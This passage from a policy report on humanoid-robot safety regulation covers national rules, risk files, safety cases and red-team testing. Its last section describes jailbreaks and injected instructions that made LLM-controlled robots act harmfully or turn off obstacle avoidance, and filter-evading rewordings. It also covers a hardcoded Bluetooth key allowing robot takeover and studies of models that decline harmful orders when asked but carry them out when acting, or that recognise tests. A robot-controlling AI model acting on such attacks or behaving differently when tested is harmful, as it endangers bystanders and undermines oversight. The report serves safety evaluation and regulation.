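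US officials fear that foreign actors could use imported robots to spy, collect sensitive data or interfere with machines remotely. Remote interference is also a safety problem, and the listing may reduce it, but the listing sets no safety test. A German company would need conditional approval to sell a hospital robot even if it had red-teamed the robot for a year, while an American-made humanoid would not need that approval even if nobody had red-teamed it.

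Robot companies disagree about the measure. In an August survey of 14 firms by MassRobotics, a Boston robotics organisation, 43% called it beneficial and the same share called it harmful, according to Le Fil Robotique. Opinions depended largely on where each firm manufactured. The sample is tiny, and the answers concern business prospects, so they don't show whether American homes or factories became safer.

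### What China requires now

Chinese law bans making, selling or importing products that don't meet mandatory national standards. China also has recommended standards, which companies can usually ignore. For humanoid robots, it has so far produced mainly plans and voluntary schemes.

In February 2026, a committee under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released a national standards system for humanoids and embodied AI. The system doesn't require makers to test anything. Huanqiu's *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* (2026) describes a six-part framework, ranging from basic terms and components to safety and ethics, within which the committee and industry will develop the actual standards. Robot Today overstates the system's force by presenting it as a way of certifying a robot's intelligence on a five-level scale.

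The ministry followed in August with a draft guideline calling for at least 100 key standards by 2028, on subjects such as capability testing and safety governance, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). In October the authorities approved the first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect in 2027, according to 家电网's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026). These six are probably recommended standards, because the ministry did not propose mandatory ones for basic matters like electrical and mechanical safety until two months later.

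China has an official robot certificate, CR, which several government departments launched in 2016. It is voluntary, according to 胡 (2026), in *国产机器人拿到全球 “安全通行证”，可直接落地欧美工厂*. Reporters who visited a testing institute in Shanghai found that every robot there is tested for product safety and electromagnetic compatibility (whether it causes or suffers from electrical interference). The maker can then choose to have the robot graded on reliability, information security, functional safety (whether safety functions, such as an emergency stop, work when needed) and intelligence, according to 许, 方 and 柳 (2026), in *活力中国调研行丨机器人上岗前有一套“全面体检*. A robot can therefore earn the basic certificate without a grade for functional safety or information security.

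胡 describes stricter requirements. He says the G2, a factory robot from the Chinese company Agibot, had to pass tests for electric shock, trapped hands, runaway programs and hacking. But the G2 obtained European and American certificates as well as CR, so some of those tests may have been for the foreign certificates or for grades that Agibot chose.

China requires outside certification for other goods, such as electric blankets, which need a compulsory certificate known as CCC. Regulators recently tightened the process by paying more attention to the factory's quality control and making the sampling and testing rules more detailed, according to 法治网's *市场监管总局（国家认监委）调整完善电子坐便器、电热毯等产品CCC认证实施要求* (2026). China could use the same system for humanoids if it decided to make their certification compulsory.

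A humanoid that chats with its owner might also fall under China's 2023 rules on generative AI. Companies must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public a service capable of influencing public opinion. These checks mostly cover the content a model generates, so a robot could pass them and still injure someone, for example by closing a drawer on their hand.

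### China's planned mandatory standards

On 2 December 2026 the ministry announced plans for nine mandatory humanoid standards. The one on ethics, which has attracted the most attention, is meant for robots that work close to people, for example in home care, childcare and services for the elderly. 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that, while switched on, these robots would have to keep reminding people that they are robots. They would need a one-click control to turn off their emotional mode, and could not encourage users to become emotionally dependent on them. A user would have to confirm any intimate physical contact.

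The ethics standard would also require informed consent for data collection, encryption of biometric data such as face scans, deletion of stored data within time limits, and permanent destruction of data when the robot is scrapped. Each robot would carry a unique code that nobody can alter, so investigators could trace responsibility after an incident.

None of this is law yet. The public comment period, from 3 to 9 December, is about whether to start the project. AiSeek's *China’s humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026), an automated news summary, gives an 18-month drafting cycle for each standard. If that is right, the standards won't be ready before mid-2028.

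The robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the ethics standard, according to *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026). Standards bodies often involve companies in drafting because the companies know the machines best. This also gives the companies a say in how strict their own rules will be.

The ethics standard, as described so far, doesn't require red-teaming or an outside audit, and it would do little to prevent most physical injuries. For example, it might require a care robot to ask a resident's permission before lifting her into the bath, but it wouldn't require the robot to check the water temperature.

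Some of the other eight standards look more useful for that purpose. According to Stan, two cover electrical and mechanical safety, and the rest cover charging equipment, electromagnetic interference, encryption, private data, data recording and overall management of the robot. Mechanical limits on force or speed would protect people regardless of the model's output, and good recordings could help investigators work out why a robot acted as it did. None of the eight is clearly about the model itself. It is also unclear who would check compliance, because a mandatory standard can leave testing to the maker unless regulators also require certification.

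### Britain, South Korea and Japan

Britain has kept the rules it inherited from the EU's older machinery directive. Under regulations from 2008, a maker must assess a machine's risks, compile a technical file and declare conformity before sale. Only a few listed kinds of dangerous machine need assessment by an outside body. Employers must also assess the risks to their staff, and write down the main findings if they have five or more employees. As in the EU, it is unclear whether the machinery rules cover a home humanoid, because they exclude many household appliances.

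The older British text has no equivalent of the new EU clause on malicious attacks. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act sets separate cybersecurity rules for connected devices, as Osborne Clarke's *Robotics at a global regulatory crossroads* (2025) notes. The Act bans easily guessed default passwords, for instance, but lets the maker declare its own compliance and doesn't require anyone to try to hack the device.

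South Korea has the clearest example of an outside check before use. Since November 2023, delivery and patrol robots have needed a safety certificate to travel on pavements. The tests cover basic competence, such as speed, emergency stopping and obstacle detection, and don't require anyone to try to trick the robot. South Korea also has a comprehensive AI law, which requires risk-management plans for uses it classes as high-impact. These include healthcare and transport, but not robots as such.

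Japan's 2025 AI law relies on guidance and public disclosure, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* notes that the law has no penalties for private companies. Japan's workplace rules matter more for robots. Employers must fence off an industrial robot that could injure staff, but guidance from 2013 lets them remove the fence if a risk assessment shows that workers won't be in danger. This gives companies a practical reason to do the assessment.

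### Robots that need no check

The clearest gap is in the rules for home robots in the United States. A company can sell a humanoid to adults without a risk file, an outside assessment of its behaviour or an adversarial test, and the FCC's usual authorisation concerns its radio equipment. When Ingold wrote in March, anyone could order Unitree's R1 for $4,900. The July listing stops new foreign models but doesn't affect American-made ones. If a robot injures a nanny or cleaner whom the family employs directly, OSHA usually won't act, because its policy is not to apply its rules to households that hire people for ordinary domestic work.

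In the United States, no federal rule requires anyone to examine how a robot behaves before it starts work among customers in a shop or hotel. A laboratory will usually have checked the robot's wiring, and the business has duties to its staff, but OSHA doesn't cover customers.

Chinese homes and care homes are in a similar position until the mandatory standards are in place. Xinhua reports that the government wants to be able to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026, before even the first six national standards take effect.

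South Korea's certificate applies only outdoors, so a delivery robot needs one to reach the entrance of a block of flats, but a humanoid working inside a flat does not.

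## What should a robot's risk file contain, and when does it become mere paperwork?

A useful risk file lets a stranger work out how a robot could hurt someone and why the maker thinks that is unlikely. Most machinery makers prepare theirs using ISO 12100, the basic international standard for assessing the risks of machines. Annex III of the EU's Machinery Regulation follows much the same steps, and ISO 14971 is a similar standard for medical devices.

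Suppose a parent asks a home humanoid to carry a pan to the sink. The pan holds two litres of nearly boiling water, and a two-year-old called Mia is playing on the kitchen floor.

### Working through the standard method

The maker first sets the limits of the machine, including who will be near the robot and how long its parts last. These limits determine which accidents the engineers consider. If the maker wrote that the robot must never carry hot liquids near children, the analysis would leave out the risk of burning a child. Parents would still ask the robot to carry hot pans near their children, so the analysis also has to cover foreseeable misuse.

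The engineers then list the hazards in every phase of the robot's life, including charging, cleaning and repair. The hot water and the robot's weight are both hazards. For AI-controlled robots, Perlo and colleagues describe causes of accidents that a list written for a factory arm would probably omit, such as misread goals and a poor grasp of everyday physics. They imagine a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table without predicting that it will fall. Such a robot might also leave the pan half over the edge of the sink.

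The engineers estimate the probability of an injury from how often Mia is near the pan, how often the robot spills it, and whether she could get out of the way. An adult might jump back, but a toddler probably won't.

The maker must reduce the risks in a set order. It could first change the design by supplying a pan with a locking lid, then add a detector that stops the robot when a child approaches. Warnings come last because they rely on a tired parent remembering the manual. Each measure can also create a new hazard, so the engineers have to go back to their list after every change. For example, a locking lid traps steam over boiling water unless it has a vent.

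Finally, the maker records the risks that remain, along with the data and assumptions behind each estimate.

### When every part works as designed

Many traditional ways of finding hazards start from a broken part, such as a failed sensor. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find accidents that can happen even when nothing breaks. Analysts name the loss they want to prevent, here a scalded child. Then they draw a diagram of what controls what. The parent instructs the VLA, the VLA directs the balance controller, a person detector can stop the whole robot, and the maker can change the software remotely. For each command, the analysts ask what would happen if it never came, came when it shouldn't, came too early or too late, or went on for the wrong length of time.

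The detector sends a stop command when Mia comes within a metre of the robot. If the command never comes, the robot may walk into her. If it does come, the robot halts almost instantly, as designed, and the water in its pan spills over the rim onto her. If the command lasts too long, the robot stands holding the pan while she pulls at its arm. Any of these could happen even if the detector and the balance controller had passed all their tests.

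A careful engineer could spot the slopping water using ISO 12100 alone, but STPA makes finding it depend less on luck. STPA's last step, though, is to explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, and for a VLA the only explanation may be that something in the training data led to it. STPA also doesn't produce probabilities, so a maker that wants to score its risks has to find the numbers elsewhere.

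### A worked hazard table

ISO 12100 doesn't prescribe a scoring system, so makers choose their own. In the illustrative table below, severity is 1 for an injury that needs first aid, 2 for one that needs a doctor but heals, 3 for a permanent injury, and 4 for one that could kill. Probability is 5 for an injury expected once a month per robot, 4 for once a year, 3 for once in a robot's ten-year life, 2 for once in the lives of 100 robots, and 1 for once in the lives of 10,000. The score is severity times probability, and the maker accepts any score up to 4.

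| What happens | No measures | With a locking lid | Further measure | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot trips over a toy and spills the water on Mia | 4 × 3 = 12 | 2 × 3 = 6 | It sets off only when nobody is within two metres of its path | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| The parent says "give that to Mia", meaning a towel, and the robot hands her the pan | 4 × 3 = 12 | 2 × 3 = 6 | The hand opens only when something supports the pan from below | 2 × 2 = 4 |
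| A malicious visitor persuades the robot to pour the water over Mia | 4 × 2 = 8 | 4 × 2 = 8 | A catch keeps the lid shut unless the pan is on a stand in the sink | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| After a software update, the robot walks faster and knocks into Mia | 4 × 3 = 12 | 2 × 3 = 6 | A separate controller, which updates can't change, limits its speed | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| The robot detects Mia and stops so abruptly that the water slops out | 4 × 4 = 16 | 1 × 4 = 4 | It slows down gradually once she enters the room | 1 × 3 = 3 |

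The lid accounts for most of the reduction in four of the rows because it makes the injury less severe. It doesn't protect against the malicious visitor, since a robot with fingers can unlock it. It also won't help if the robot itself falls on Mia, which would need its own row.

Even with a score of 4, the fall still has a probability of 2, which means one burn that needs a doctor for every 100 robots. If 10,000 robots are in use for ten years, falls alone would burn 100 children, or ten a year. A regulator reading the file should ask for that figure, because it is much easier to judge than a score of 4.

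The final score in every row is also at or below the maker's pass mark. That should make an inspector suspicious, since engineers who know the pass mark can adjust a guess until the row passes.

### Which numbers are guesses

The severity scores are fairly reliable. The maker can drop the full pan a few hundred times, measure how much water gets past the lid and work out how bad the burn would be. It can also count how often the robot falls in a laboratory, but the robot may fall more often in Mia's kitchen, which has more rugs and toys.

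The probability of a misunderstood instruction is much closer to a guess. Engineers can look up how often a type of switch fails, but no such table exists for a VLA. How often it misunderstands would depend on how thousands of families talk and what they leave near the pan. If the final probability in that row should be 3 instead of 2, the score rises to 6 and the row fails. In a fleet of 10,000, burns rise from ten a year to 1,000.

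It is doubtful that attacks by malicious visitors occur at a steady rate. If someone posts a video of a trick that defeats the catch, the trick could work in every home that week. There is also less research to draw on. Sárosi found that most studies of humanoid safety concentrate on physical safety and fewer address cybersecurity. The update row is even harder to fill in, because the new model may not exist yet.

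A maker can still fill in these rows honestly. It can enter a range, such as 2 to 4, and note whether the range came from tests, a similar product or the engineers' opinion. It can also state in advance what would prove the estimate wrong. A probability rating of 2 means about ten handover burns a year across 10,000 robots. If the maker learns of ten in the first month, it should reopen the row and probably stop the robots from carrying hot pans in the meantime.

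### Turning a row into an argument

A risk table lists scores without the reasoning behind them, so a reader who doubts a score of 2 in the handover row can't tell what would have to be true for it to be right. A safety case sets out that reasoning, and some standards for AI-controlled machines, including UL 4600 for autonomous vehicles, are organised around one.

For the handover, the maker's claim might be that the robot will not burn a child by giving them a pan of hot water. The argument is that a simple controller in the hand, separate from the VLA, decides whether the fingers may open, so the hand will hold on even if the VLA completely misunderstands the parent. As evidence, the maker could report that testers held the pan in mid-air and sent 5,000 commands to open the hand, and it never let go. The case must also state its assumptions, including that the hand stays closed if the battery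 dies and that anything supporting the pan from below is furniture rather than a person.

That last assumption is wrong. The Figure 03's fingertips can detect a force of three grams, according to the trade magazine CLM, so a humanoid could feel something taking the weight of the pan. But it might not be able to tell whether that was a worktop or Mia's outstretched hands. Even if all 5,000 tests were genuine, the claim would still be false, because none of them involved a child reaching up.

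The maker could respond by letting the hand open only over surfaces someone marked during set-up. The case then depends on two new assumptions, that this person marked the right surfaces and that Mia isn't sitting on one of them. Each round of criticism produces a specific change to the robot or thing to check, which a score of 4 would not.

A safety case takes more work than a table. It can also mislead, because the writer starts from the conclusion that the robot is safe and then looks for support. It therefore needs a reader who tries to refute it.

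### Who knows what

No single company or person knows enough to write the whole file. The model developer knows what changed between versions and what the training data contained, including whether it showed anyone carrying hot liquids around children. The robot maker knows how hard the arms can hit, how the robot falls and where its cameras can't see. The installer knows there is a step between the kitchen and the hall. In a factory the installer would be the integrator, but in a home it may be a delivery technician or the parent using an app. The operator, in this case the parent, knows that Mia runs through the kitchen whenever the doorbell rings.

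Accidents can happen when the company that makes a robot and the company that develops its model each rely on the other to control a risk. The developer may assume that the maker has limited the robot's walking speed, while the maker assumes that the developer trained the model to slow down near children. Both assumptions are reasonable, but if neither company writes its assumption down, the robot may walk past a child at full speed.

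The robot maker is best placed to own the file, and EU law already makes it responsible for the assessment. The developer should give the maker a list of known failures and a description of each new version before release. The installer should confirm the assumptions about the building. A parent can answer a few questions during set-up and press a button to report a near miss, but isn't going to write a hazard analysis.

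Figure develops its own model, so it can handle the first of these exchanges internally. Other makers may build on free models. Perlo and colleagues mention open-source resources from companies such as Physical Intelligence and Unitree. A maker that downloads a model may have no contract that entitles it to ask how the developer trained it. In that case, the maker should treat the model as an unknown and enforce the important limits outside it, as with the catch on the lid.

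### The Nimrod safety case

Dividing the work can also leave everyone believing that someone else has checked it. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The government appointed a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate.

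Haddon-Cave (2009) concluded in *The Nimrod Review* that the Nimrod's safety case should have caught the danger and didn't. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". According to a press report copied in News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air pipe, and BAE Systems had given the ministry and QinetiQ a "misleading impression" of its assessment of that piping. The review also criticised QinetiQ for supporting the work without checking it properly. Many of those involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because the type had flown for more than 30 years. A robot company could easily make the same assumption after a year of accident-free demonstrations.

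In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the result "paper safety". He said its symptoms included excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing, audits that looked only at process, and a lack of input from the people who operated the aircraft. A robot maker could reproduce most of these by hiring a consultant to write the file in an office. The consultant would know how to format a hazard table but wouldn't know that Mia runs when the doorbell rings.

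Haddon-Cave still wanted these documents. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", so that writers would begin with what could go wrong. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists the review's six principles for writing them: "Succinct, Home-grown, Accessible, Proportionate, Easy to understand and Document-lite". Keeping the file short is difficult for a general-purpose robot, because one pan of water has already taken up five rows and a household has hundreds of chores. A maker can keep the file readable by grouping chores that share a hazard. A single analysis of hot liquids could cover the pan, the kettle and the bath, with separate rows only where the chores differ.

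The Nimrod example shows that having a file, and even an independent adviser, is weak evidence that a machine is safe. It is only one example, so it can't show how often safety cases fail or how many accidents good ones have prevented.

### The allegations against Figure

A lawsuit against Figure alleges almost the opposite problem, that the company documented too little. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He says Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

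Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint, in which Gruendel alleges that Figure had no formal safety procedures, incident reporting or risk assessment for its robots when he arrived in 2024. He also alleges that its chief executive and chief engineer "expressed a dislike of written product requirements". He says they did approve a safety plan, but that the company weakened it after showing a version to investors. He further alleges that a robot in a July 2025 test hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull, and that another robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee.

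Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson said the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would "thoroughly discredit" his "falsehoods" in court. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blogger's summary of the case, adds details that help each side. According to the complaint, Figure told Gruendel at the time that it was dismissing him because of a change in business direction, and he had received a good review five weeks earlier. But in June 2025, Gruendel had publicly praised Figure's "safety-forward approach" in a post about its battery. In December 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) reported that no trial had tested any of the claims.

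A compulsory risk file would have made part of this dispute easier to settle. If Figure had assessed its robots' risks, it could produce a dated document, and if it had weakened its safety plan, two versions of the file would show the change. The impact test also belongs in a risk file, because it bases a severity score on a measured force. But a file would not have made anyone act on it. Gruendel says he put his warnings in writing and executives ignored them.

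### Who should see the file

In the EU, the maker keeps the file until an authority asks for it. This is cheap and protects trade secrets, but outsiders may not know whether the file exists until somebody gets hurt. By then, the maker has a strong reason to alter it to make itself look better.

If makers had to file the risk file with a regulator before sale, they couldn't rewrite it unnoticed. The regulator could also compare files, and would notice if one maker had overlooked a hazard that the others had considered, such as a child's outstretched hands. But the regulator would need staff who could understand the files, and buyers might mistake a filed document for an approved one. The Ministry of Defence missed the danger in the Nimrod aircraft even though it helped to write the safety case, so handing a regulator thousands of pages would probably achieve little by itself.

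Publishing the risk file would let more people criticize it. A parent or a rival engineer might notice that a toddler's hands can support a pan. But attackers would also learn from a full file which tricks the maker had failed to stop. Companies might also write more cautiously, knowing that an injured customer's lawyer would read every line, and engineers can't use a file full of vague wording.

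A combination would avoid most of these problems. The maker could publish the limits of use, the remaining risks and the assumptions a household has to meet, such as marking the right surfaces. It could keep the detailed tests and attack results for inspectors. It could also give the regulator a cryptographic hash of the full file, a short code that changes if anyone edits a single character, to prove that it hadn't altered the file later. The regulator could then read a sample of files closely, starting with those for robots that carry hot water around children.

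## What would a required red-team test involve, and what have such tests found?

A red team can replace some of the guesses in a risk file with evidence. In the example of Mia and the pan of hot water, the maker assumed that a malicious visitor would defeat the lid's catch only once in the lives of 10,000 robots. Nobody can look up that number, but testers could spend a few weeks trying to make the robot pour the water and show the maker how hard it is. Since 2024, researchers attacking AI-controlled robots have usually succeeded quickly, although some newer models and added safeguards have resisted attacks much better.

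The main robot laws don't prescribe how to run a red-team test. EU financial law does for banks, and lawmakers could reuse much of it in a rule for robots.

### What testers can attack

Testers can target the instructions a robot receives, what it sees, its learned movements, its network connection or the objects around it. Any of these can lead to an injury, either because someone intends harm or because the designers overlooked an ordinary situation.

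| Target | Somebody intends harm | Nobody intends harm |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A visitor talks a home robot into pouring hot water over a child | A parent says "give that to Mia", meaning a towel, and the robot hands her the pan |
| What the robot sees | A false sign sends a warehouse robot into a walkway, where it hits a worker | Steam hides a child from the cameras, and the robot walks into her |
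| Learned movements | A sticker designed to confuse the model makes an arm swing into a bystander | The robot presses a lift button far too hard and crushes a finger that is in the way |
| Network connection | An intruder takes control of a humanoid and walks it into someone on the stairs | The connection drops while a remote operator is steering, and the robot keeps walking |
| Surrounding objects | Somebody leaves a knife on the fruit, hoping the robot will pick it up and cut a person | A cook leaves the knife there by accident |

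Malicious and accidental dangers call for different evidence, even when the robot faces the same situation whoever caused it, as with the knife in the last row. Accidental dangers such as a steam-filled kitchen come up fairly regularly, so testers can sample ordinary situations and estimate how often the robot fails in them. An attacker keeps trying until something works and then repeats it, so for attacks, whether a weakness exists and how much effort it takes to find matter more than how often the robot fails in ordinary use.

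Li and colleagues point out that if a robot learns from experience, someone who corrupts its memory once could cause the same unsafe behaviour repeatedly.

### Tricking the planner

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early test, which is now mainly of historical interest. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, they used RoboPAIR, a program that searches for jailbreaks automatically, on an Nvidia language model for self-driving cars, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot with a GPT-4o planner, and Unitree's Go2 robot dog, which used GPT-3.5. For each system they chose seven harmful acts, such as hitting a pedestrian or blocking an emergency exit, and tried each act five times.

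The systems complied in 9 of 105 attempts when the researchers asked directly for the harmful act, and in all 105 when they used RoboPAIR. Even fixed prompts written by hand worked in at least 30 of 35 attempts on each system. The driving model only produced plans, but the Go2 physically carried out the actions. The researchers could also get the Go2 to turn off its obstacle avoidance. A better language model might have refused, but the maker could also have prevented this by giving the planner no access to that setting.

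Those models are long out of date. In June 2026, Dorzhiev tested five others in *RIPA*, this time by putting instructions on objects for the robot's camera to read. A simulated wheeled robot was supposed to drive to zone A, and the attack succeeded if it drove to zone B instead. Dorzhiev ran each of three attacks 100 times on every model.

| Model | Parameters | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
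| Gemma-3n | About 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | About 284 billion | 99% | 93% | 61% |

These results show no steady trend by model size. The models also come from different developers, who trained them differently, so the study can't isolate the effect of size. Still, the results give regulators a reason not to exempt a robot from testing based on its model's size. Dorzhiev tried spoken versions of the attacks only on DeepSeek's model, where they worked in 89 of 90 runs, even when the speech software garbled the words.

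After five runs, the third attack seemed to work on DeepSeek's model every time, but its success rate over 100 runs was 61%. The model answered too late in another 15% of runs. Dorzhiev counted those as failed attacks, so the true rate may be higher. Dorzhiev recommends at least 100 runs as a baseline, but the models ran on a setting that makes them give nearly the same answer to the same input each time. This makes 100 runs of one attack closer to repeating one test than to running 100 different ones.

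### Harm without a trick

Some robots will attempt harmful orders without a jailbreak. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and gave it orders such as "put the knife in the toy basket". In 15 trials on the real arm, the model never refused. It completed the harmful act four times, and the other 11 attempts failed because the arm was clumsy. When Grover showed the model the same camera images and asked whether it would carry out the order, it declined all 15 times. It accepted all 15 harmless orders, so it wasn't just refusing everything.

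Grover also cites RoboHarm, an earlier test on real hardware, in which GPT-6 Astra refused 2 of 100 harmful instructions and carried out 60. The 60 included 17 of 20 attempts to stab a baby doll.

Alt (2026), in *SayDo*, studied harmless-sounding orders in dangerous surroundings. For example, somebody asks the robot to clear away a knife when the only free space is a child's toy box. Alt gave eleven tasks of this kind to six recent models, first as questions in a chat and then in stages that ended with the model controlling a simulated arm. The 11,480 episodes included harmless versions of each task and versions with a safe way out. The models chose the dangerous action in 14% of the hazardous chat episodes and 47% of those with the simulated arm.

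Three models with downloadable weights accounted for the increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for instance, went from 2% to 80%. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%, and the two GPT models never exceeded 10%. A regulator that read only the chat results would have thought DeepSeek's model about as safe as the GPT models. In 73% of all unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting.

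One of those GPT models was GPT-6 Astra, which never refused on Grover's arm, and Alt adapted the knife task from Grover's. A likely reason for the difference is the software around the model. Alt's set-up let the model talk to the user and stop at any point, while Grover's offered only one way to give up, meant for impossible goals. The studies differ in other ways too, so this explanation isn't certain. But the contrast is a good argument for testing the complete robot that customers will buy, because a safe result for its model may not apply to the robot.

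### Clumsy and careless movements

A robot can also make a sensible decision and still hurt someone while carrying it out. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) re-examined simulated tests of VLAs for problems such as excessive force and collisions with nearby objects. Fifteen models completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks but did something unsafe in 18% to 28% of episodes. In a set of kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful attempts broke at least one safety condition. These aren't injury rates, since knocking over a cup may count as a violation. But a test that recorded only whether the robot finished the task would have missed all of these violations.

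In a simulated button-pressing task in *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026), three leading models pushed the button past the end of its travel with forces of 70 to 138 newtons, roughly the weight of 7 to 14 kg. The models had no touch sensing and couldn't judge the force from camera images. A force limit in the arm would fix this, but better training against jailbreaks wouldn't.

In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for dangerous arrangements of ordinary objects. They kept the instructions the same, added one object to each simulated scene and moved it up to ten times to try to make the robot do something unsafe. The average attack success rate ranged from 65% to 96% across six VLAs. The researchers then ran two of the models on real Franka arms, which completed three simple tasks, such as putting a pear on a bowl, more than 90% of the time. After they added a knife or some cups, the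 arms grabbed the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task.

The more capable models in this study tended to be more vulnerable to attack. OpenVLA completed 77% of its ordinary tasks and had the lowest attack success rate, at 65%. An improved version completed 97% of its tasks, but its attack success rate was 91%. One reason may be that a clumsy robot often fails before it can do harm. Eleven of the 15 harmful attempts on Grover's arm also failed through clumsiness, so a robot that looks safe in testing may become dangerous when its maker improves its grip.

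Zhang and colleagues deliberately searched for bad positions, so these rates don't predict how often accidents will happen in homes. A maker can still use them to see which arrangements to worry about, and someone could easily leave a knife on a pear by accident.

### Can a maker train for the test?

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, cost less than red-teaming and make robots easier to compare. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test physical common sense. In the first version, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), two models already agreed with the reference answers on about 90% of questions based on hospital injury reports.

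*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, which added videos and a test of whether models respect a robot's physical limits. The three strongest models of the time identified the most likely injury from a written description 92% of the time on average, but did worse with videos. In the limits test, a model was given a limit, such as the heaviest load the robot could lift, and had to point to suitable objects in a picture. Depending on the model, 39% to 75% of the answers broke those limits. The tested models are now more than a year old, so their successors may well do better.

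Jindal and colleagues also trained models on similar problems, and the trained models beat every leading model. This training would be useful if the skill carries over to an unfamiliar kitchen. But if the models mainly learned the style of the questions, a maker could use the same training to pass a compulsory test without making its robot much safer. Models can also recognise a test. They often suspected a test when Alt presented the hazards straight away, so Alt hid each hazard after one or two routine jobs. A regulator could hide hazards in the same way, write new scenarios for every test, and keep them secret until the robot arrives.

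In July 2026 Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks a human for help when it is unsure. The announcement, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), called the company's new reasoning model its safest yet for robots on benchmarks for following safety constraints and working near people. But the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), tells customers not to use the model for safety-critical work. According to *ARC* (2026), ASIMOV-Agentic checks a model under test conditions and doesn't determine what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

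### One key for every Unitree robot

Attacks through the network can affect many robots at once. In 2025, researchers disclosed UniPwn, a flaw in robots from the Chinese company Unitree. The encryption key for Bluetooth set-up was built into the robots' software, according to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026). An attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of a robot and use it to infect others nearby. This resembles the mass hijacking that worries Vermeer and colleagues at RAND.

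Two of the people behind the disclosure also examined Unitree's G1 humanoid with a colleague. They took it apart, analysed its software and watched its network traffic (*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, 2025). A buyer can do all of this without the maker's help, so a regulator could too. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the robot sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without telling its operator, but they called its security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot.

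An attack success rate is a poor measure of a flaw like UniPwn. Once somebody has the key, the attack should work on every robot that still accepts it. Averaging this result with hundreds of failed jailbreaks in a test report would hide the most important finding.

### How well do defences work?

The most thoroughly tested defence is RoboGuard, which checks a language-model planner's plan before the robot acts on it (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, 2025). The maker first writes general rules, such as "do not physically harm anyone". A second language model reads the robot's map and turns the rules into precise constraints, for example that the robot must never drive to a particular person. This model doesn't receive the user's instructions, so a jailbreak aimed at the planner doesn't reach it directly. A conventional program then blocks the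 plan if it breaks any constraint.

RoboGuard was tested against the seven harmful acts from the RoboPAIR study, using ten wordings of each in three types of simulated environment. It cut the success rate of RoboPAIR's jailbreaks from 92% to 2.3%. The rate was 5.2% when the attackers could see the map and RoboGuard's constraints and adapt to them. On a real Jackal robot, all 35 jailbreaks worked without RoboGuard and none worked with it, and the robot still completed all ten safe tasks.

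RoboGuard needs an accurate map, so an attacker who corrupts the robot's view of the room could weaken it. It also needs a readable plan, which VLAs don't produce. Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that checks a VLA's internal activity for signs of danger and stops the robot if it detects them. It reduced attack success from 91% to 31% on familiar tasks and from 98% to 47% on new ones. The robot's success rate at ordinary work also fell, by 4 percentage points on familiar tasks and 10 on new ones. The two defences were tested against different attacks, but protecting a planner currently looks much easier than protecting a VLA.

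Grover's question about whether the model would carry out an order might also work as a simple safeguard. But Grover tested it only on recorded images from the start of each trial, so nobody knows whether it would help if Mia ran into the kitchen halfway through a task.

Dorzhiev tested a filter that looks for suspicious wording. It stopped all the known attacks, but 58 of 570 attempts (10.2%) using reworded versions got through. Two of the 19 rewordings caused all 58 failures, and each worked at least 93% of the time. An attacker who found one of them could succeed nearly every time, so a rule should require testers to report the worst result as well as the average.

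### How banks do it

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. It requires those whose failure would matter most to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. In these tests, testers imitate the criminals or hostile states likely to attack that firm.

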